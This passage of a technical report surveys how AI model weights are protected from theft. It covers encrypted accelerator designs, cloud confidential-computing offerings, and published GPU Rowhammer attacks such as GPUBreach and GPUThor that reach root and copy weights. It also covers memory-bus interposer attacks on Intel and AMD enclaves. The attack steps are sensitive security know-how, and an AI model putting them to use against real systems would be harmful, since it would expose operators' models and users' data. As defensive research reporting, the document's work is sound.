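All three get raw data without the serving program's record of where each weight is stored. They usually have little need for that record, because serving programs load a model's layers in order and store them in large contiguous blocks.

CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the 2-megabyte pages that hold the weights across GPU memory. The operator can have it reshuffle the pages periodically. It also fills spare PCIe capacity with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over the same link.

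Jain and colleagues tried a known memory-copying attack on models running on L40S GPUs. In about eight hours, they could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. In a simulated PCIe tap on a small classifier with two possible answers, CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

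CloakLM needs no new hardware and had no measurable effect on response times when it reshuffled the pages at most once every 1,500 steps. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic slows loading by 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, so a 125-gigabyte share of a model would take more than two minutes longer to load.

The results show that CloakLM defeats reassembly by trial and error, because a 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be in any of about 10³⁵ orders. But each page contains real weights, and a thief who has copied them all can keep them until someone finds a better way to reassemble them. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

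They also assume that the attacker cannot read the page tables, which is demanding, since those tables are in GPU memory too.

CloakLM alone does not protect against a malicious administrator, because it trusts the hypervisor and the host's operating system. Inside a confidential virtual machine, it could add some protection if an attacker got past the GPU's access controls. Jain and colleagues proposed this combination but did not test it, and the L40S does not support confidential computing. On a confidential GPU, the dummy traffic might take bandwidth from real data on the much slower encrypted link.

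## Inference chips designed to keep models secret

As far as NVIDIA's documents show, a confidential GPU leaves the weights in plaintext in its own memory and depends on an enclave in the server's main processor. Researchers have designed AI accelerators that avoid both weaknesses. These chips encrypt everything they store off-chip, including the weights, and some do not rely on the host for security at all. The published designs exist as simulations and FPGA prototypes. Google, Amazon and AMD make accelerators that work differently, and these companies mostly promise less protection.

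### Why protecting memory is normally expensive

Secure processors usually encrypt memory in *counter mode*. The chip encrypts a number, the counter, to get a string of random-looking bits, and combines those bits with the data. It can prepare the bits while waiting for the data to arrive, so decryption adds little delay. But it must never use the same counter twice with the same key, because an attacker could then compare the two encrypted blocks and learn about their contents. The counter therefore includes the block's address and a version number that increases with every write.

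An ordinary program can write to any block any number of times, so the processor has to record every block's version number, and these do not fit on the chip. Intel's older SGX enclaves, for example, store a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block, which adds 11% to storage and memory traffic (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020, *MgX*). For a 125-gigabyte share of a model's weights, the version numbers would take up almost 14 gigabytes.

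Keeping version numbers in ordinary memory also allows replays. The chip computes a tag for each block from the encrypted data, the address, the version number and a secret key, and stores the tag with the block. However, an attacker can put back an old block together with its matching tag and version number. To prevent this, the chip builds a *Merkle tree* by hashing the version numbers in groups, then hashing those hashes, and so on up to a single value that never leaves the chip. Checking one block can require fetching several levels of the tree. In the MgX simulations, conventional protection increased memory traffic by 29% and made inference 15% slower.

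### Deriving version numbers from the layer

A neural network is much more predictable than an ordinary program. Its layers run in a known order, and each one reads its weights and the previous layer's output, then writes its own output. A chip can therefore compute the version number of any block from the current layer, without looking it up.

MgX does this with two counters on the chip, one for the inputs processed and one for the models loaded. The version number of a layer's output is the input number followed by the layer number. All the weights share one version number, the model count, because they don't change while the model is in service. They can safely share it because each block's address is also part of its encryption counter.

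Suppose the chip is processing input 42. Layer 2 writes its output to address 8000, with a tag based on version 42-2. Once layer 3 has read that output, nothing else uses it, so layer 4 writes its own output to the same address, with a tag based on version 42-4. An attacker then restores layer 2's block and tag. When layer 5 reads address 8000 to get layer 4's output, the chip derives the version number, 42-4, from its own schedule. It recomputes the tag with that number and rejects the block because the stored tag doesn't match. If the chip had read the version number from memory, the attacker could have restored 42-2 as well, and without a Merkle tree the block would have passed.

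The input number lets the chip detect data replayed from an earlier request. If an attacker replays layer 4's output for input 41 while the chip processes a later input, the layer number is correct, but the tag doesn't match because it was computed with version 41-4. The model count similarly lets the chip detect a replayed block of weights from a model it ran earlier.

MgX therefore needs no stored version numbers and no tree. It still stores tags, but each 8-byte tag covers 1 kilobyte instead of 64 bytes, so the tags for 125 gigabytes of weights take up about 1 gigabyte. The simulated slowdown was under 1%. With 8 bits of the version number for the layer and 56 for the input, a chip that processed 1,000 inputs a second could run for more than two million years before it ran out of version numbers and needed a new key.

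### GuardNN and TNPU

The same Cornell group, Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, used this idea in an accelerator that does not trust its host. A session runs as follows:

1. The model's owner checks the certificate for a private key inside the chip and agrees on a session key with the chip.
2. The owner sends the weights encrypted with the session key. The chip decrypts them, encrypts them again with a key that only it holds, and writes them to memory.
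3. The host tells the chip which operations to run and in what order.
4. The chip encrypts the results with the session key before it releases them.

The host can choose any sequence of operations, but no instruction outputs secret data in plaintext. If the host supplies a wrong version number for a read, the chip merely decrypts the block into nonsense. This reduces the trusted code to about 22,000 lines in the prototype, compared with millions for an enclave on an ordinary processor.

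The design assumes that the model's owner also supplies the inputs and receives the outputs. In a commercial service, customers receive the outputs, so the developer needs to know that the host ran the intended model rather than another combination of permitted operations. GuardNN has an optional integrity mode for this, in which the chip signs a record of the weights, the input, the output and every instruction it executed.

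On an FPGA running four image-recognition networks, encryption slowed GuardNN by at most 3.1%. Hua and colleagues tested the integrity checks only in simulation, where the full protection slowed inference by about 5%, compared with 25% for the conventional method. (The paper's text gives the average as "1.05%", but its comparison table shows 1.05 times the normal run time.)

TNPU, which another group published in 2022, also doesn't use the tree. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as generating all version numbers in on-chip caches. GuardNN's designers say it has a smaller trusted computing base and lower overhead than TNPU.

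All these savings concern memory outside the chip. MgX and GuardNN assume that nobody can observe or alter what happens inside it, and they exclude leaks through power use and electromagnetic emissions. They also treat the network's structure as public, so only the weights and data are secret.

### From image networks to language models

The largest network in the MgX tests was AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model. GuardNN's simulations included BERT, an early language model that analyses text but does not generate it.

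A model that writes text keeps a cache of intermediate results for the whole conversation and rereads it for each new token, so the chip must know the version number of data it wrote hundreds of steps earlier. Under the rules of MgX, many blocks can share a version number as long as the chip writes to each address only once under that number, so one number per conversation might be enough. A thousand simultaneous conversations would then need only 8 kilobytes of version numbers on the chip. Serving software that shares or rearranges parts of the cache would complicate this scheme, which neither paper tested.

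Encryption speed is a harder problem. GuardNN calculates that 344 small encryption circuits could keep up with the memory of Google's first TPU, adding 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power use. That memory delivered 34 gigabytes a second. Current datacentre accelerators read several terabytes a second, around a hundred times as much, so by the same calculation they would need more than 30,000 circuits. Modern manufacturing makes each circuit smaller, and faster ones exist, but "negligible overhead" on a 2015-era chip does not show that encrypting today's high-bandwidth memory would add little area or power.

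Xuan and colleagues address this problem with a chip that has one full encryption engine and uses simple extra logic to stretch its output over several blocks. The earlier Securator design used four engines side by side. Stretching the output is a less standard use of the cipher, so cryptographers would need to examine it closely. The chip also checks data at the level of small blocks, the tiles into which it divides a layer's work, and whole layers.

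In simulation, the design ran 12.3% faster than earlier protected accelerators, but this figure does not compare it with an unprotected chip. Part of the gain comes from avoiding repeated checks where tiles overlap in image networks. Language models consist mostly of plain matrix multiplications, which have no such overlaps, so they may gain less.

Recent work has also tried to protect language models using existing chips. *TZ-LLM* (2025) protects a model on a personal device, where the device's owner may be the thief. The neural processor switches between an ordinary mode and a secure mode. In secure mode, only a small trusted driver can reach the processor's controls, and the processor may read protected memory. The large ordinary driver still helps schedule jobs, but the trusted driver checks each secure job before starting it. This allows secure inference without a new accelerator, but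 it relies on access control and so lacks the main advantage of MgX and GuardNN, which is that someone who reads the memory chips directly gets only encrypted data.

Enclaves on commercial accelerators are not limited to NVIDIA's. *EnclaveX* (2026) also lists Graphcore's IPUs, processors designed specifically for AI.

### Google's TPUs

Google uses its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for its own models and rents them to customers. It has offered the two groups different protection.

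Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on data from people's phones and is meant to keep Google itself from seeing that data. A technical brief from Google says the service uses a "hardened TPU platform", starting with the sixth-generation Trillium chip, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (another name for an enclave). The machines run only attested software, administrators cannot access the workloads, and the hardware is protected against physical theft of data. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the system relies on an AMD-based enclave to isolate memory from the host.

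Private AI Compute protects user data from its operator, Google. Google owns the model, so it did not design the system to keep the weights from itself. Barring administrators from the workloads should still make it harder for a dishonest employee to copy the weights from a running machine.

Customers who rent TPUs to run their own models have had less protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey of accelerators by elsiejang1, reports that a Google representative confirmed in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing on the chip. The seventh generation, Ironwood, checks its firmware when it starts, but the survey found no public documentation of memory encryption. In its list of supported configurations, Google still states that TPUs cannot be attached to confidential virtual machines, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own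 Axion chips*. A developer who rents these chips gets separation from other tenants but has to trust Google with the weights.

The TPU 8tx, which Google announced on 9 November 2026, is meant to change this. AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). It combines an existing TPU with AMD server processors. The AMD enclave checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it read protected memory directly. AMD says that weights, prompts and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit.

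AMD promises only "hardware isolation" while the TPU is computing. The chip has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and neither company says in its description that this memory is encrypted. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. The design resembles NVIDIA's more than GuardNN's, because a flaw in the host processor's enclave could expose the weights.

The 8tx is aimed at developers whose models run in datacentres they do not control. Vahdat writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026) that customers can now install TPUs in their own datacentres, and Google says selected customers will be able to do so with the 8tx. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists the chip as "coming soon", so nobody outside Google has yet tested the company's claim of a near-zero loss of performance.

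### Amazon, AMD and Apple

Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips run in servers built around Nitro, Amazon's security hardware and software. According to elsiejang1, Nitro strongly isolates customers' machines and can attest that approved software is running before a key service releases the key to the weights. Nitro's enclaves have historically covered only the main processor, and the survey found no public documentation of memory encryption on the accelerators. Once the weights reach a Trainium chip, the developer depends on Amazon's platform to prevent unauthorized access to them.

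AMD's Instinct GPUs can join a confidential virtual machine through SEV-TIO, an extension of AMD's processor enclaves. The processor authenticates the GPU and encrypts the link to it, which protects weights and user data from the operator in transit. According to elsiejang1, the GPU has no enclave of its own, so this protection does not cover data in the GPU's memory.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute on servers with its own chips, to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The system is designed to keep users' data from everyone, including Apple. Like Google, Apple owned the models its service ran, so theft by the operator was not the main concern.

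That changed in June 2026, when Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, its first use of another company's datacentres. Google Cloud (2026) names Intel and NVIDIA as partners. The Google-hosted part therefore seems to rely on commercial enclaves that any developer can buy, rather than on Apple's own chips. Apple still presents the service as protection for users, but an enclave that stops Google's staff from seeing a user's request should also stop them from seeing the weights loaded beside it.

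| Chip or service | What it protects from the operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillium and Ironwood TPUs, rented | Nothing specific; separates tenants from one another | Available |
| Google Private AI Compute | User data | In service |
| TPU 8tx | Weights and user data, by the makers' account | Coming soon |
| Trainium with Nitro | Weights until approved software decrypts them | Available |
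| AMD Instinct with SEV-TIO | Weights and user data on the host and the link, not in the GPU | Documented by AMD |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | User data | In service, now also on Google Cloud |

### Simulated chips and chips that outsiders can test

The simulations of MgX and GuardNN give good evidence of how much extra memory traffic the protection causes. They cannot reveal mistakes in how a finished chip stores its keys or handles a debugging port, because the simulator does not model those parts. Even GuardNN's FPGA prototype could not securely attest its own circuits, so its designers treat it mainly as a demonstration that the functions work.

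Tests on finished chips can reveal things that a simulation of memory traffic leaves out. For example, the host could still read some registers on the H100, and Asad and Grunseid measured token-copying delays on Blackwell.

Google's chips have had less public scrutiny of this kind. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reports that an external auditor validated the initial design of Private AI Compute, but the hardware can have faults even if the design is sound. The 8tx could be easier to examine if customers have it on site and Google's terms allow them to open the case.

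## Laboratory attacks on GPU memory

NVIDIA's workstation cards have had more public testing than Google's chips, because anyone can buy or rent one. Since 2025, university researchers have repeatedly broken the ordinary isolation between programs on these cards. When confidential mode is off, that isolation keeps other programs from accessing the weights.

### Data left in local memory

An earlier attack, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), affected other makers' GPUs and only had to read data left by a previous program. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that some GPUs do not clear local memory (a small, fast store inside each core) when a program finishes, so the next program on that core can read it. An attacker only has to run ordinary GPU code on the same machine as the victim. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

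LeftoverLocals found that a program could read data another program had left in local memory on GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's. ECC and the IOMMU don't prevent the leak, because no bits change and the data never leave the GPU. Clearing local memory between programs does. The leak threatens users' conversations more than the weights, since local memory holds only the small pieces of data that a core is working on.

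### One flipped bit in a weight

The later attacks all use Rowhammer. GPUs hold weights in DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program rapidly accesses one row many times, cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The program never accesses the rows whose bits it flips, so page tables do not stop it. Memory makers have added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around it.

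Researchers had known of Rowhammer in ordinary server and PC memory for more than a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed it on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer* (2025). On an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, they produced eight bit flips in four banks (sections of a memory chip), or about 16 per gigabyte.

In this experiment, the attacker and victim take turns using one GPU with ECC turned off. The attacker runs ordinary CUDA code without special privileges. The IOMMU is not involved because the attack happens entirely on the card.

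Lin and colleagues used the bit flips to damage five image-recognition networks. Each weight was a 16-bit number with a five-bit exponent, which sets the number's scale as in scientific notation. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536 (2¹⁶), so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of one of the networks, ResNet50, from 80% to less than 0.1%.

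The position of the flipped bit within a weight matters much more than which weight it hits. Of the four flips tested, two hit the top exponent bit and ruined all five networks, usually within eight attempts at placing a suitable weight on the weak cell. The other two changed only the finer digits of a weight and barely affected accuracy.

An operator would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong. Subtler sabotage needs several flips in chosen places. GPUBreach, a later paper by Lin and colleagues, cites a study that jailbroke language models with at most 25 targeted flips. That would be hard on a card that yields only eight flips, all in places determined by its weak cells.

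The Toronto group told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025. That July, NVIDIA wrote in a security notice that the researchers had shown system-level ECC mitigates the problem (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). These cards come with ECC off by default. Turning it on used about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' tests. Cloud customers may not be able to turn it on. When the group prepared GPUBreach, two cloud companies were renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

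### One flipped bit in a page table

In April 2026, researchers published three attacks on a more valuable target, the GPU's page tables. The attackers flipped a bit in one of their own page-table entries so that the entry pointed to another page table. Their program could then edit that table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory without flipping any more bits.

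This let attackers use Rowhammer to steal weights as well as tamper with them. Flipping a bit in one weight damages the model but reveals nothing about the other weights. The GPUHammer paper suggests that attackers might slowly infer data from which bits flip, but it did not test this on a GPU. An attacker who controls the page tables, however, can copy all the weights on the card or rewrite them precisely.

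*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, is the first of the three. They tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations and found nearly all of the A6000s vulnerable. Their method produced an average of 129 bit flips per bank, compared with two for GPUHammer. On an A6000, it let an unprivileged program read and write all of the GPU's memory and all of the server's.

The attack reached the server's memory through another field in the page-table entry, which records whether a page is on the GPU or in the server. An IOMMU that confines the GPU to its permitted addresses blocks this route. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the attack needs the IOMMU to be off, which is the default firmware setting.

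Wan's *GeForge* describes a similar attack that corrupts a different level of the page tables. Like the previous attack, it can reach server memory only if the IOMMU is off. *GeForge* reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. On the 3060, the attack produced a root shell, which gives full control of the host. According to The Hacker News, desktop and laptop GPUs currently offer no ECC, so many owners of such cards cannot follow NVIDIA's advice to enable it.

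GPUBreach, the third attack, used an A6000 with ECC off. Lin and colleagues copied language-model weights from GPU memory and secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. They also changed one branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of image models from as high as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so an operator who checked only the weights would find no damage.

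An A6000 holds at most 48 billion parameters at one byte each, so these experiments used models far smaller than a trillion parameters. The attacker also has to send the copied weights out of the building. But even if a server's owner does not share the card with strangers, an intruder could run the attack from an ordinary account or hide it in a software package that the owner installs.

### From the GPU into the host

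GPUBreach went further than the other two attacks because it took over the host with the IOMMU on. An IOMMU has to let the GPU reach some host memory, including the buffers that carry the GPU's messages to its driver. Normally only trusted controllers on the GPU write these messages. Once the attackers controlled the page tables, their own program could write them too.

The driver accepted these messages without checking them properly. One message contained a count of its own parts, and the driver copied that many parts into a buffer that was too small. The excess overwrote neighbouring data, including a pointer that the driver used soon afterwards. This let the attackers make the driver write a value of their choice anywhere in the operating system's memory. They used this to change their program's user ID to that of root, the account with unlimited rights.

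Lin and colleagues read the driver's source code and found dozens of places where it trusts data from the GPU in this way. Some of these places have checks, but NVIDIA includes them only in debugging versions of the driver. The attack worked on a range of driver versions from 545 to 580. It also worked on an L4 server card and a laptop RTX 3080, though the researchers had to simulate the flipped bit because they could not flip bits in either card's memory. Host takeover therefore depends on flaws in the driver, which an attacker could also exploit after finding another way to control a GPU's page tables.

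A thief who controls the host can access not only the contents of one GPU but also the other GPUs in the server, the weights in server memory while they load, and the keys that decrypt the stored copy.

Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its earlier Rowhammer notice. The researchers also informed Google, which paid them a $600 bounty.

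### What capability hardware would have changed

The researchers attacked an ordinary processor, but the steps of GPUBreach show fairly clearly where a CHERI processor would have intervened.

It would not have prevented the bit flips, because Rowhammer involves no out-of-bounds access. Capabilities on the GPU itself, as in the Cambridge prototype, would not help either. The attacker's program stays within the virtual addresses its capabilities allow, but the corrupted page table maps those addresses to someone else's memory, so every capability check still passes.

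The driver's out-of-bounds write is different, because the processor would have stopped the copy at the buffer's end if the driver had held a capability covering only the small buffer. Whether the capability was that narrow would depend on how the programmers set the bounds. CHERI compilers usually give each block of memory one set of bounds, so if the buffer and the pointer beside it were in the same block, the copy could still have overrun into the pointer.

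The validity tag would have provided a second chance to stop the attack. Data from the GPU would have overwritten the pointer and cleared its tag, so the processor would have refused the driver's next write through it. The attacker would probably have crashed the machine instead of taking control of it. This protection would require NVIDIA to adapt its driver to CHERI and someone to make a CHERI server processor.

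Neither defence would have protected the weights on the GPU, because the attackers could already read them before sending the driver the first false message. Capabilities would have kept the attackers out of the host, including its keys and its other GPUs.

Capabilities would not have stopped GDDRHammer or GeForge from reaching the host. With the IOMMU off, the GPU writes directly to server memory without the processor checking the access. The attacker can then change a plain number, such as a user ID, which has no capability tag for the write to clear.

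NVIDIA could also fix the known driver flaws without new hardware. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver copy everything it reads from the GPU into a private buffer and check it before use. This is the better first step because operators could install the new driver on existing servers. Capabilities would be more useful against memory errors that the driver fix missed, although they would not catch a false value that leads the driver to a wrong decision while staying within memory bounds.

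### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

ECC was a good defense against all of these attacks until August 2026, when the Toronto group published *GPUThor*, a much more intense form of Rowhammer. The researchers ran it on four cards with ECC off and counted bit flips in four banks of each. They also measured how long a complete takeover like GPUBreach's took with the new method and with GPUHammer's.

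| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips | Takeover time, GPUHammer method | Takeover time, GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

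About one bit in 23,000 flipped on the A5000. That rate approaches the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that Blacksmith caused in DDR4, a type of memory used with ordinary processors.

The blocks with several flips matter most for ECC. NVIDIA does not publish its code, but the researchers infer from their tests that each 16-byte block of data has one extra byte of check bits. Codes of this type allow only certain combinations of data and check bits, and any two valid combinations differ in at least four places. The number of flips determines what happens next:

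- **One flip.** The block is one change away from the correct combination and at least three away from any other. The ECC circuit restores the bit, adds one to a counter of corrected errors, and lets the program continue.
- **Two flips.** The block is two changes away from the correct combination and may be equally close to others. The circuit knows that the data are wrong but cannot tell how to repair them. On these cards, the GPU stops every running program and needs a reset.
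- **Three flips.** The block may now be only one change away from a different valid combination. The circuit "repairs" a fourth bit, which completes the change to the wrong data, and reports a corrected error. This is silent data corruption.

The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider did not let them turn it on. The Hacker News reported in August that a day of testing on one bank produced 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The full paper covers four banks and gives 94 uncorrectable errors, an average of about one an hour, and still only one silent corruption.

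Each uncorrectable error takes the card out of service until it is reset. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, as the paper assumes for cloud machines, an attacker could keep the card down for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to cause, the A6000 marked itself as eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

The researchers also gained root on the host with ECC on, by two routes. After a double flip, the GPU runs for a moment before it shuts down, and programs can use the damaged data in that time. This was long enough to take over a host with its IOMMU off. The triple flip did not cause a shutdown, so the researchers reused the GPUBreach attack on the driver and succeeded with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

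| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Off | Not involved | Altered weights |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | Off | Off | Read and wrote all GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Off | Off | The same, and root on the host |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | On | Stole weights; root on the host |
| GPUThor, double flip | A6000 | On | Off | Root on the host |
| GPUThor, triple flip | A6000 | On | On | Root on the host |

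The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC on, but the GPUThor paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The method that bypasses both defences depends on a single triple flip on that card. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack, since it produced two triple flips with ECC off.

ECC still increases the time an attacker with GPUThor needs to take over the A6000 from about a minute to days. During those days of preparation, the card may crash or record a suspicious number of corrected errors. An operator who monitors the error count has a good chance of catching the attack, although according to the paper, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

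### NVIDIA's revised advice

The researchers informed NVIDIA of GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance in August, which OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power for research, summarised for its members. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who may share a GPU. It recommends datacentre products for customers who need more assurance. It acknowledges that a driver update alone cannot fully solve a hardware problem.

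NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the double-flip attack, but the triple-flip attack worked with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's advice would be stronger if the company also committed to checking the data its driver accepts from the GPU.

A lasting fix has to come from the memory or the chip. *GPUThor* suggests stronger error correction, memory that counts how often a program activates each row, and integrity checks. ECC is designed for accidental errors, which are extremely unlikely to flip three bits in one block. A cryptographic tag on each block, like those in the MgX and GuardNN accelerators, would detect any number of flips with near certainty. The chip would still have to stop when it detected damage, so an attacker could keep interrupting the service.

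### Datacentre memory and confidential mode

All the cards on which these teams flipped bits use GDDR6. Developers usually run their largest models on GPUs with HBM, for which the published evidence is more reassuring. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e when they tested GPUHammer, and the much stronger GPUThor produced none on an A30 with HBM2. GPUThor also failed to flip bits on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. NVIDIA says it saw no flips on HBM2e or GDDR6X either, according to The Next Web.

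These tests do not show that HBM is immune. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips with laboratory test equipment. HBM2e and later versions also correct single flips inside the memory chip, which could hide a weakness from an attacker who causes only a few. Better methods can also change such results quickly, as they did on the A6000, where flips per gigabyte rose from 16 to more than 114,000 in just over a year. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's own notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect. None of these five Rowhammer studies tried to flip bits on an H100 or B200.

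The A100 and later datacentre GPUs handle uncorrectable errors better, by stopping only the affected program instead of everything on the card. *GPUThor* argues that a triple flip could still lead to a takeover on these GPUs, because their ECC has the same limits. An attacker would first have to produce a triple flip, and the researchers have not produced even a single flip on a card with HBM.

Confidential mode should stop attacks by another tenant, because it gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine. The GPUHammer paper makes this argument but does not test it, and the GPUBreach paper lists the effect of confidential mode on its attack as unknown.

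The argument does not cover an intruder who already runs an unprivileged program inside the confidential virtual machine. Encrypting the links and locking out the host would not stop that program from repeatedly accessing the GPU's memory. If it corrupted a page table, it could probably read the plaintext weights. Forging messages to the driver should be harder than on an ordinary machine, because the driver and the GPU encrypt much of their communication in confidential mode. But an attacker who wanted only the weights on that GPU would not need to forge messages.

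## Attacks on encrypted server memory by people with physical access

A confidential virtual machine keeps the weights and their decryption key in encrypted server memory until the GPU has its copy. In 2025 and 2026, researchers carried out four attacks on the memory encryption of Intel and AMD server processors. Each used an interposer, a device fitted between a memory module and its socket. The attacks exploited two gaps in the way the processors use the cipher, and none broke the cipher itself.

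### Identical data, identical ciphertext

Intel's server processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks and mix each block's address into the encryption. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext (Intel, 2026). Such encryption is called deterministic, and AMD's processors use it too.

Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" at one address. An attacker learns nothing from seeing the ciphertext once, but over time will see the same two ciphertexts recur. Once the attacker finds out what one of them means, they can read every later answer. An attacker can compile a dictionary in the same way for any block that takes only a few values.

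Weights are a poor target for this method because, at one byte per weight, a block holds 16 weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because a program often works through a key a few bits at a time and fetches one of a small set of values at each step. An attacker who recovers the right key may not need to read the weights from memory.

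Intel suggests that programs mix random data into vulnerable blocks. If they do this just once, the attacker only needs a larger dictionary. Adding new random data at every write protects better but uses more memory.

The second gap is the lack of a freshness check. The processor decrypts an old value in memory just as well as the latest one. Intel TDX has an optional *cryptographic integrity* mode, which stores a 28-bit tag with every 64 bytes and rejects data that don't match their tag. The processor computes the tag mainly from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key. The calculation doesn't depend on the order of writes, so old data still pass if their old tag is with them.

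Intel's paper rates confidentiality protection against physical attacks as partial in both the default mode, *logical integrity*, and the stronger mode. For integrity under physical attack, it lists no protection in the default mode and partial protection in the stronger mode. It lists no protection against physical replay attacks in either mode.

### Why servers lost the integrity tree

Intel's first SGX enclaves, on PCs, encrypted the same data differently on each write and used an integrity tree (a Merkle tree of version numbers) to detect replays of old data. But they protected only a small area of memory.

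Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* why Intel dropped the tree for servers. Each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but the processor may have to fetch that level too when it reads data. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), the move to servers increased encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of about 2,000. The tree would have needed four more levels to cover this, since three would multiply its coverage by only 512 (8³) and four would multiply it by 4,096 (8⁴).

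The fetches were already slowing programs that used SGX heavily, and the tree takes up memory that the server's owner has paid for. Customers had also started to put whole applications inside enclaves instead of a few small secrets. Without the tree, protection adds only a short encryption delay to each memory access.

AI developers benefit from this choice. At one byte per weight, 512 megabytes cannot hold even a model with one billion parameters.

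Johnson and colleagues list the first SGX as protecting confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hardware attacks, but the server version as protecting only confidentiality, and only if the attacker sees each ciphertext no more than once. Intel first published this in March 2021, more than four years before the attacks.

### WireTap and Battering RAM on DDR4

Attacks on the memory bus used to look expensive. Lee, Jung and colleagues watched the bus to learn which addresses an enclave was using (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for that kind of equipment.

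WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, brought the cost below $1,000 in October 2025. Its passive interposer records traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the researchers used it to extract an SGX machine's attestation key. The attack broke confidentiality, and the loss of this key also made attestation unreliable. In comments quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers warn that someone who steals the key could run code outside an enclave and pass it off as code running inside a genuine one.

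Battering RAM, which a team including KU Leuven disclosed at about the same time, costs around $50 and works against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Its active interposer exploits another consequence of removing the tree. If two addresses lead to the same place in memory, an attacker can use one to change data that the processor protects under the other. The tree used to detect such changes, but now Intel's firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

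The Battering RAM device behaves normally during that check. It later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which the researchers say allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). The data's integrity and freshness are therefore no longer assured. KU Leuven reports that the team extracted sensitive information from protected servers, and that Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for the team's earlier BadRAM attack.

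WireTap and Battering RAM both applied only to older servers with DDR4 memory.

### TEE.fail and the GPU's attestation

Within weeks, the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5 with TEE.fail, which they disclosed on 28 October 2025. Like WireTap, TEE.fail is passive and costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack.

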